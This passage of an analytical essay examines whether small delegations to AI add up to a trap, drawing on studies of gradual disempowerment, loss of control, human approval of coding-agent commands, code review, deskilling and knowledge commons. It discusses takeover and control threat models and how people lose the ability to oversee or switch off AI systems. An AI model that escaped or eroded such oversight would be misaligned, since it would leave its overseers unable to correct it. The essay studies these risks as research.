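Competition alone does not make a trap, though. Suppose the insurer ends up with four assessors instead of 40. It saves 36 salaries of $60,000, or $2.16 million a year, and pays $160,000 for the AI system. The remaining $2 million comes to $20 for each of its 100,000 policyholders. If every insurer does the same, competition may force them all to pass the saving on to customers. Nobody gains when herdsmen overgraze a pasture, but here customers get cheaper insurance. The delegation leaves people worse off only if its harms outweigh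 that saving.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that competition often gives firms a reason to keep control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes to be worth deploying. The argument is convincing when the firm pays for the mistakes. An insurer whose system accepts false claims loses money within days. But when the system wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss and the insurer saves money.

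### Costs that the approver does not see

The premise about harm would be true if the harm appeared only after the managers had moved on, or mainly outside the firm. A manager who had to deal with the errors himself within a few weeks could stop delegating, and the premise would then be false. Researchers have begun to measure some of the harms, such as weaker checking, lost skills and fewer jobs for beginners, but the most serious claims are about harms that are much harder to measure.

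The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an AI catastrophe in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk". The *decisive* route is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a very capable system. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. This resembles Odum's description of the Everglades. Her account does not depend on the second premise, because harms can accumulate whether or not the decisions behind them were reasonable. Some of the harms she lists are intentional.

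"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a mechanism closer to Kahn's. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers and readers. These needs give ordinary people influence that no law grants them. If AI systems do the work instead, that influence shrinks, even when every system does exactly what its owner wants. The losses can also reinforce each other, because companies with more economic power can shape both politics and culture.

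The insurer's assessors could once win better pay by threatening to strike. After the 20th approval, the four who remain can't stop the company from settling claims by striking. None of the managers was making a decision about strikes, and none of the cost comparisons included this effect. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen to citizens in general. They distinguish a *relative* loss of influence, where people have a smaller share of power but may live well, from an *absolute* one, where they may be unable to secure what they need.

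### Objections to "Gradual Disempowerment"

One objection is that people would still own companies and still vote. Shareholders receive dividends without working, and pensioners have plenty of political influence although most no longer work. Another objection is that AI systems that reliably served their users could warn them about the process and help them resist it. The main danger would then be the familiar one, that AI systems do not do what their users want.

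Kulveit replied to such objections in a follow-up essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2025). He found that when he raised a problem with the state, people relied on markets to correct it. When he raised a problem with markets, they relied on culture, and when he raised one with culture, they went back to institutions. The hard part of the problem kept moving, like the pea in a shell game. He also criticised the habit of leaving the whole problem to future AI systems.

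His reply succeeds against anyone who expects institutions to rescue one another when all of them are weakening. Ownership, for example, protects shareholders only while courts enforce it. But the reply does not show that they would all weaken together. The pensioners are evidence that a person's vote can keep its value after their labour has lost it, though they may be a poor guide to a country where almost nobody works, because they live among younger workers who pay taxes and expect to draw pensions themselves.

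Researchers could test some of the theory's claims. If governments came to draw less of their revenue from wages, the theory would be supported if they also paid less attention to what voters wanted, and weakened if voters kept their influence. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how much influence people have, so that a decline would be visible early.

### Whether people could take the work back

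The insurer could test whether each step makes it harder to go back by estimating, after every approval, how long it would take to undo all the approvals so far. After it delegates windscreen claims, two assessors can return to their old work within a week. After it delegates the 20th kind of claim, going back means finding and training 36 people while claims keep arriving. If the insurer could hire experienced assessors from an agency the next month, the premise that going back gets harder would be false. That might be possible if it were the only insurer to automate, but if all insurers had, there would be no experienced assessors to hire.

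Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy as people lose the skills they would need to take over again, their livelihoods come to depend on automated processes, and switching those processes off becomes more and more disruptive. They compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. The comparison suggests a weakness in their argument, because people can be locked into depending on something and still control it. Societies depend completely on electricity, but engineers and regulators still decide how the grid runs, and few people want to be rid of it.

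The question is which forms of control people keep as they delegate to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. On this definition, people lose control when they can no longer do what they want, even if no AI system gains it. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. This kind of loss does not require AI that is cleverer than people, and Chin and colleagues think the potential for it has existed for a long time.

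They name four things that someone in control needs: the ability to set and change goals; the ability to repeatedly see what is happening, decide what to do and act on it; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and an organisation whose parts pursue compatible goals. An insurer that stops sampling the AI system's decisions can no longer see what is happening. If it has nobody to reopen refused claims, it may see the errors but be unable to correct them. It could lose either ability long before its AI supplier noticed any change.

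Chin and colleagues also argue that control exists at different levels and belongs to particular people. The insurer's directors may have given up control over individual claims but still decide what its policies cover and how much it pays out in total. Meanwhile, claimants may have lost the chance to explain an unusual case to a person. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who says control has been lost should specify who lost it and what they can no longer do.

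Delegation alone therefore does not amount to permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their analysis, people first transfer authority, then their influence erodes, and finally they lose realistic ways to restore it. Each stage needs its own evidence. The insurer could interrupt the process by keeping ten assessors in practice or by insisting on a contract that lets it change suppliers, and a regulator could require it to offer a human review.

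Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about this because they expect adoption to be slow. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the spread of those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and working methods around it. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults and write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, with tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

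This is Lindblom's argument for small steps, and it also depends on quick results and steps that can be reversed. An insurer that automates one kind of claim a year sees wrong payments at once and can learn from them, but it notices a shortage of experienced assessors only when it needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual harms like this seriously. They think that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality, concentrated power and lost trust matter more than a sudden catastrophe. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about how fast change will come and how well existing institutions can respond.

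### Whether people would refuse the total

Under Kahn's pledge test, each of the insurer's policyholders would say how much he would pay every year to have a person decide his claims. Automation saves each of them $20 a year, so if the average answer is $30, they lose overall. If it is $5, they gain an average of $15 each and would have approved the change. Asking whether they like AI deciding claims, without mentioning the $20, would not show whether they gain or lose.

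Policyholders and the 36 assessors who leave are both affected. If each assessor finds a job that pays $30,000 less, together they lose $1.08 million a year.

| Average value of a human decision to a policyholder | Policyholders' yearly gain or loss | Assessors' yearly loss | Result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.5 million gain | $1.08 million | $420,000 gain |
| $12 | $800,000 gain | $1.08 million | $280,000 loss |
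| $30 | $1 million loss | $1.08 million | $2.08 million loss |

If the average value is $12 and the policyholders are much alike, a vote would approve the automation by a huge majority, although the assessors would lose more than the policyholders gain. That loss is an externality, but the policyholders would not be rejecting the result of their own choices. Only in the last row would the people who chose the steps refuse the total, as the premise requires. In the first row the policyholders could compensate the assessors and still come out ahead, though arranging the payment would itself take a large decision.

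People have accepted the combined results of similar small decisions before. Building owners replaced lift operators with push buttons one building at a time, until the operators had lost their jobs and the skill had almost disappeared. Bringing them back would now be expensive, but few passengers would want it enough to pay for it. Someone may also give up control over small things to get more of what matters to him. For example, a patient might let an AI system manage his appointments so that he can spend more time with his children.

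Nobody can yet say whether people would accept a future with far more delegation than this, because people don't know what it would be like. Their wishes may also change as they get used to it. People who grow up never having spoken to a claims assessor might pledge nothing to keep one, either because they have learned that assessors were unnecessary or because they don't know what they are missing. A trial that restored human decisions for some customers for a year would help show which explanation is right.

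### How a panel of experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts rate something anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, each judging only those they knew about. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. For this risk, 127 experts claimed expertise.

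Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if firms and governments took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or a harm such as the global collapse of democracy. They gave every risk at least 5 percent and only five risks more than 10 percent. Loss of human agency was not among those five either, so its estimate was between 5 and 10 percent.

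Even 5 percent is high for such an event within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

The design could also have made slow harms look smaller. A trap that takes 30 years to close would do little damage by 2030, even if all five premises were true. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. Relying too much on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th in severity but eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, which is consistent with slow harms being underrated.

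The experts' written comments suggest that they had different harms in mind. One thought that millions of interacting AI agents might become so important that people could no longer switch them off to find out what was wrong, and compared this to releasing an invasive species. That comment describes delegation that people can't reverse. Another expert was thinking of people who depend on AI for emotional support and harm themselves, which has little to do with separate approvals. The experts' average rating is therefore only indirect evidence about piecemeal delegation.

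For most of the 24 risks, the panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and held the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it most responsible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by the same team, argues that a developer who slows down to improve safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. This is the same incentive as in the shared pasture, and it supports the premise that the harm falls on others, though only as expert opinion.

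The experts disagreed about who was responsible for the loss of human agency. One held users mainly responsible, and wanted them to know more about AI and think harder when they delegate. Another held developers mainly responsible, because their designs determine how much freedom people keep before anyone has approved anything. Training might prevent much of the problem if the insurer's managers cause it by delegating carelessly, but it will not bring the assessors back if each manager has already approved sensibly.

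## Costs that return to the person or firm that delegates

Delegating can trap a person or firm even when they bear the harm themselves, as smoking can, if the harm comes late or goes unnoticed. Researchers have looked for two such harms from delegating to AI, less careful checking and lost skill, mostly among programmers and doctors.

### Permission for one action at a time

Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs commands on a developer's computer. For most of its history it asked for permission by default before each action. Developers may prefer to let it act without asking, because each approval takes a few seconds and interrupts their work.

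In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people used this choice. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The time the agent spent working alone also rose smoothly, without a jump when a better model came out, which suggests that people extended their trust gradually. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some users may only have been changing the default to suit a preference for independence. The comparison may also be skewed because people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

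Experienced users kept paying attention to the agent. They interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they stepped in more often when something seemed unusual. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the whole task. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because a developer who is asked to approve every action can refuse one without interrupting the agent.

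Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement, reports that people who were still being asked for approval approved 97 percent of requests. That rate does not alone prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the commands deserved refusal. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

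The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and developers guarding their own files may do better. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Still, the catch rate was 13.6 percent, so developers could do much better than the testers without being careful.

A developer could approve requests by habit and still be making a sensible choice. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who spends 30 seconds on each request and catches every danger works 8.3 hours for each dangerous command. One who spends five seconds on each and catches 13.6 percent of the dangers works 1.4 hours. The extra time is worthwhile only if a dangerous command does more than about eight hours' worth of damage on average. A developer whose files are backed up may knowingly accept the risk of quick approvals.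 On a company's live database, the same habit could be a trap, because each quick approval saves 25 seconds but the eventual loss may take weeks to repair.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its single requests. They looked harder at larger decisions, but the gap also reflects that a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. The result still fits Kahn's distinction, because the plan is the one point at which the developer decides about the outcome as a whole.

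In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) connect the problem with an old management idea, the *span of control*, meaning the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee. They argue that designers need to know how many AI agents a person can supervise without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Critical tasks may justify expensive, accurate supervision, while routine tasks can do with less. They also want stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

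In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most individual approval requests, on its plans for individuals and teams, with an automated check. In the company's experiment, the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. People blocked only six that the check had missed, so using both would have stopped 943. These are the company's own figures about its own product. If they hold in ordinary use, the change lowers the risk for most users, but it also hands the job of checking to an automated system. A developer can quickly change the setting back, but that will not restore anything the agent has deleted in the meantime.

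### Code that colleagues do not read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers at a software company submitted from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

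| | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output therefore rose 2.09 times, but AI did not cause all of the increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, and with that of coworkers whose use had not changed in the same months. They cautiously estimated that AI raised output 1.46 times. Developers had chosen when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

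If the shares in the table applied to the same months as the counts, the number of pull requests each developer submitted that no colleague reviewed rose from about two a month to about 14. The number that received a written comment rose only from roughly eight to nine. Reviewers were doing about as much careful reading as before, but the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

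Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review and took about 20 percent longer to go from that review to merging. The shortage of reviewers affected both kinds of pull request.

So far the company has seen no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but only because total output grew faster than reversals, which rose by about 40 percent per developer. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature, within either one or two weeks. Neither measure would detect a hidden defect or code that proves hard to change in three years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly,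 but that they cannot rule out slower damage.

The company's technology chief had chosen and announced the target, so its delegation was not purely piecemeal. But the target counted merged work and left out how much of that work people would read. Late in the period the company began to let an automated process approve some changes, so by then managers had knowingly accepted part of the loss of review. A cost may still appear, but nobody has found one yet. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects, so its figures are a poor guide to the average firm.

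*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, another person reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, while the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to less than 30 percent.

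Review is even rarer in open-source projects, where volunteers often share the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests made by a person together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Changes submitted by AI alone got far more attention, and only 1.3 percent of the rejected ones had no review or comment. Maintainers may check less carefully when a human colleague has put their name to the work, even if that colleague has read little of it.

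### Doctors working without the assistant

A developer who reviews less code can start reviewing again, but someone who has forgotten how to do the work will find it harder to recover. The best-known evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

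In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The doctors were very experienced, with an average of 27.6 years in practice and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

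The drop could have come from something other than AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation and found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

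In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a trial in Norway in which thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

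| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more with the AI, and after its removal their performance was not clearly different from the start. Their detection rate appeared to rise from 31.9 percent at the start to 36.3 percent in the last phase, but the difference almost vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few of the examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed throughout.

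These results may be compatible with the Polish ones. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after it was removed. The Norwegian researchers suggest that the loss may fade with time. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker on the screen might need a few weeks to readjust to searching unaided, and an average over 100 or more examinations could hide that temporary loss.

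The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest lasting loss. The odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times what they had been (margin of uncertainty 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the corresponding figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Both margins include, for example, a 20 percent loss in the odds, although the two studies measured different outcomes. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They were also still learning during the trial, which lasted almost two years, and ordinary progress could have masked some damage from the AI.

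Even if the Polish loss is real, it has to be set against what the AI adds on the days it is on. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with such systems and 36.7 percent without, a gain of eight points. Combined with the Polish loss of six points on days without AI, that gives a simple break-even:

8 × *s* = 6 × (1 − *s*), so *s* = 6/14, or about 43 percent

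where *s* is the share of examinations done with the AI. A clinic that uses it more often than that finds more adenomas overall, and one that uses it less often finds fewer. In the Polish centres the share was about 53 percent, so on these figures they came out slightly ahead. But Budzyń and colleagues raise a possibility that would spoil the sum. If doctors in the trials had already become worse at working unaided, part of the eight-point gain is really a loss in the group used for comparison.

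Patients bear most of the harm from a missed adenoma, so the Polish case is only partly a one-person trap. The doctor is also affected, because he performs worse when the AI is off. He would not notice this, since nobody sees the growths he misses. The doctors had no earlier study to warn them. If the Norwegian result is right, they could recover their skill by working without the AI for a while.

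Learning with the AI from the start might also help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with such a system later performed better examinations. They reviewed past records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

### Learning a skill with help

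The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before they used AI. People who use AI while still learning may never acquire the skill, and may not know they lack it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who had AI help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster at the task. Screen recordings showed that engineers who handed the work to the AI tended to score lower than those who kept thinking it through, but the engineers chose how to work, so the difference in scores may have other causes.

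This is an odd trap, because the engineers gave up some learning without saving time. Perhaps their reward was that the work felt easier. The harm was also nearly immediate. The quiz followed the task, so we can infer little from it about how much either group would have remembered a month later. An engineer who found he did not understand the library could still go back and study it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three stages, with AI available only in the second. In the last stage, people who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Those who used the AI also performed better with it than they did alone afterwards, so anyone who judges their ability by their assisted work will overrate it. A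 player on Herrnstein's money machine might make a similar mistake by crediting a key with a good return without noticing how it affects later returns.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which all students improved during a study session, and those with access to AI improved by about a quarter more. They still had the advantage a week later, when everyone took a test without help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes what is evidently the same trial, by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants and a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student past about 61 percent of those without AI. The gain was concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain ideas. Students who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use the AI.

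In contrast, a group of trials with 1,222 participants found that people did better work while they had the help and worse work afterward. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The trials therefore disagree about the average effect but mostly agree that this group loses. In each trial, participants chose how to use the help, so the experiments do not prove that someone who learns badly from ready-made answers would do well by asking for explanations. They do make it hard to say that AI help in general causes delayed harm. A student who asks for an essay an hour before the deadline may also know what he is giving up.

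Most of these experiments last minutes or days, so they don't show whether a firm's staff would still have skills they hadn't needed during five years of delegation.

### Firms and clinics that went back

Stanford's outpatient endoscopy unit tried an AI system for three months. Its doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with the system and 41.8 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhou, who works there, says the unit did not continue with it, although the question remains under discussion. The unit stopped because it saw no benefit, not because of any delayed harm. Going back was easy because the trial was short and the doctors had kept their skills.

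Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a better-known example of a reversal. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of about 700 full-time staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, so it took back only part of the work. The lower quality was a delayed harm that the firm had not properly accounted for, but it noticed the problem and changed course in little more than a year. This account does not include the cost of the reversal.

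Customer service is also an easy case, because a company can train new staff in weeks or months and plenty of people have done similar work elsewhere. The insurer would find its experienced assessors harder to replace.

Known reversals make delegation look easier to undo than it is. A firm that returns to human staff may announce it, since customers like to hear it. A firm that wants to return but can't find the people has no reason to say so, and a firm that has not noticed its loss cannot report it. To estimate fairly how often firms can reverse delegation, researchers would need to follow a group of firms from the day they delegated and record how many tried to go back, how many succeeded and how much they spent.

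The software company that He and colleagues studied could restore its old review habits, because the reviewers still work there. It is also not tied to a single AI supplier, since it has already replaced one tool with another. But to give written comments on 39 percent of its present output, reviewers would have to comment on about 17 pull requests a month per developer, nearly twice as many as now. At the rate the company had reached by April 2026, each developer also adds about 170 changes a year that no colleague has looked at. A new review rule would apply only to later changes, so somebody would still have to read the old ones, perhaps after their authors had left.

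## Costs that fall on others: shared knowledge, entry-level jobs and competing laboratories

A software company can order its programmers to start reviewing code again, but nobody has that kind of authority over whether programmers answer one another's questions in public, how many beginners an industry trains, or how fast rival laboratories improve their models. In each case, a person or firm can gain by using AI while other people bear most of the loss, much as each traveller at Ithaca gained by driving and helped deprive his neighbours of a train.

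### Questions that programmers no longer post

Programmers have long taken their problems to Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answer questions and anyone can read the answers for free. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the number of questions posted in July was 99.3 percent below the peak of March 2014, which must have been around 200,000. The monthly total fell from 17,938 in December 2024 to 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,076 in June 2026. The rise in July is too small to show a recovery.

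Suppose a programmer with a bug needs 20 minutes to write a clear question for the site, and the answer would later save 100 strangers five minutes each. If he makes the small decision to ask an AI model instead, he saves most of the 20 minutes and the strangers lose more than eight hours between them. But they can ask the model too, and it may answer them faster than the site would have. Ithaca's travellers had no such substitute for the train, which they wanted for days when they couldn't drive. The site's decline hurts programmers only where the models answer badly, perhaps because the software is new and nobody has explained it in public.

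Nobody asked programmers whether they wanted to keep Stack Overflow, and many might not have pledged much for it. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the start of a slow, steady decline to around June 2020 and suggests that strict moderators drove newcomers away by closing their questions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, sped up the decline.

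*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence of how much ChatGPT contributed to the fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with platforms whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 percent within six months. That leaves most of the total fall unexplained, but the estimate covers only the first six months, when the models were much weaker.

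An early study of Stack Overflow offered some hope. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that after ChatGPT's launch, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or roughly 1,700. Neha Sharma, who ran the study with Simin Li, concluded that people still had a role in solving new problems. If the increase was 1,700 posts a month, people had previously been posting more than 40,000 such questions a month. In July 2026 they posted 1,442 questions of every kind. Programmers may be solving new problems as often as ever, but they have mostly stopped doing so on Stack Overflow.

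### Software whose users never visit

Koren and colleagues studied a related loss in *open-source software*, which anyone may use and adapt free of charge. Its developers often depend on users' attention, because someone who reads the instructions on a project's website may buy a paid extra, hire the developers as consultants or report a fault. In *vibe coding*, a person describes what he wants and an AI agent chooses and combines the software packages. He may not know which packages he is using, so he never visits their websites.

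In one model, a developer pays to build a software package before knowing how good it will be, then publishes it if the expected reward from its users covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Better packages attract more users, and every new package draws some users away from the others. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward per user, so if that reward halves, so does the number of packages.

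AI agents make existing software easier to use, which also makes new software cheaper to build, because programmers build it partly out of old software. But if only people who use software directly reward its developer, the average reward per user falls by the share of users who switch to agents. Koren and colleagues calculated that if 70 percent switch, the cost of building a package falls by about 12 percent and the reward per user by 70 percent.

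Putting their preferred values into their formulas gives these changes for the same case:

| | Only developers use agents | Users switch to agents too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 16% more | 74% fewer |
| Packages published | no change | 70% fewer |
| Average quality | 5% higher | 5% lower |
| Value to users | 5% higher | 36% lower |

Developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward per user fell by no more than about 11 percent. If all of developers' income depended on use, a person who used a package through an agent would have to bring them at least 84 percent as much income as a direct user.

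The 36 percent loss depends on Koren and colleagues' assumption that users switch between direct use and agents more readily than they switch between packages. If the reverse were true, users would gain from agents under the same formula, even with fewer packages to choose from. The estimate for switching between packages comes from a study of video games, because nobody has measured it for open-source software, and the estimate for switching to agents comes from experiments with earlier coding assistants.

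Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, broadly fits the model. Downloads have kept rising while public questions about it have fallen. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation were about 40 percent lower than in early 2023 and that revenue was down by close to 80 percent. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so something else may also have reduced it. Koren and colleagues give no comparable revenue figures for other projects.

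Agents can also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool for transferring data, said that 20 percent of the security reports in 2025 were worthless AI output, and that volunteers spent hours checking faults that did not exist. The sender of such a report spends a minute on it and may hope for credit.

Users of open-source software never got to decide whether it should survive. To save it without slowing the adoption of AI, Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with developers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians. Agents already identify the packages they load, which would help measure use. Like Costanza's charge on a further bid, this would change the cost of each step without requiring a vote on whether the software should survive. But the companies would have to act together, since one that paid while its rivals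 did not would have higher costs.

### Knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) made a similar argument about knowledge in general. A mechanic who traces a strange fault fixes one customer's car and learns something he can pass on to other mechanics. An AI agent could tell him how to fix the car, but in their model its answer adds nothing to the knowledge mechanics share. If people cut their own effort sharply when an agent helps them, shared knowledge shrinks, and each loss can lead to further losses until little remains. Making the agent more accurate can therefore leave people worse off, because the better answers don't make up for the knowledge people stop producing.

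*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of the model, lists several weaknesses. The result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. The trials with students and programmers suggest that the reduction varies a good deal. The model also sorts knowledge into fixed kinds and assumes that AI cannot produce the general kind. People have raised similar alarms about thinking many times before, and the appraisal describes the proposed remedy as politically doubtful. It concludes that collapse is not inevitable and recommends better ways of collecting knowledge that people have checked.

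In both models, better AI can make people worse off because people are the only source of something AI needs. Only human developers start new packages in the model of open source, and only human effort adds to general knowledge in the model of knowledge collapse. The case for either result weakens as agents become better able to write their own packages or make discoveries that others can check and use. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. But an AI company does not have to publish what its model finds, so knowledge could grow while less of it remained open to everyone.

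### Beginners whom no firm hires

Suppose a beginner costs a firm $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $65,000, so the firm can train him at no loss. Then an AI system becomes able to do the same work for $15,000. Employing him now costs the firm $45,000 a year more than using the AI system, or $90,000 over two years of training. Once trained, he brings his employer $40,000 a year more than his pay, or $160,000 over four years. Firms as a group would gain from training him. But if there is an even chance that he will leave for a rival as soon as he is trained, the firm can expect only $80,000 back, so it doesn't hire him.

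If every firm reasons this way, all of them may run short of experienced people years later. In Cross and Guyer's terms, this is a collective trap for the firms, with an external cost for the young people who never get entry-level jobs. But the firms are trapped only if they still need experienced people then. If AI systems can do that work too, the firms will have avoided paying to train people for jobs that no longer exist.

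Each manager decides about one vacancy, not how many programmers or accountants the country should have in 2035. Governments make that larger kind of decision about doctors when they fund hospital training posts, but they rarely do so for office work.

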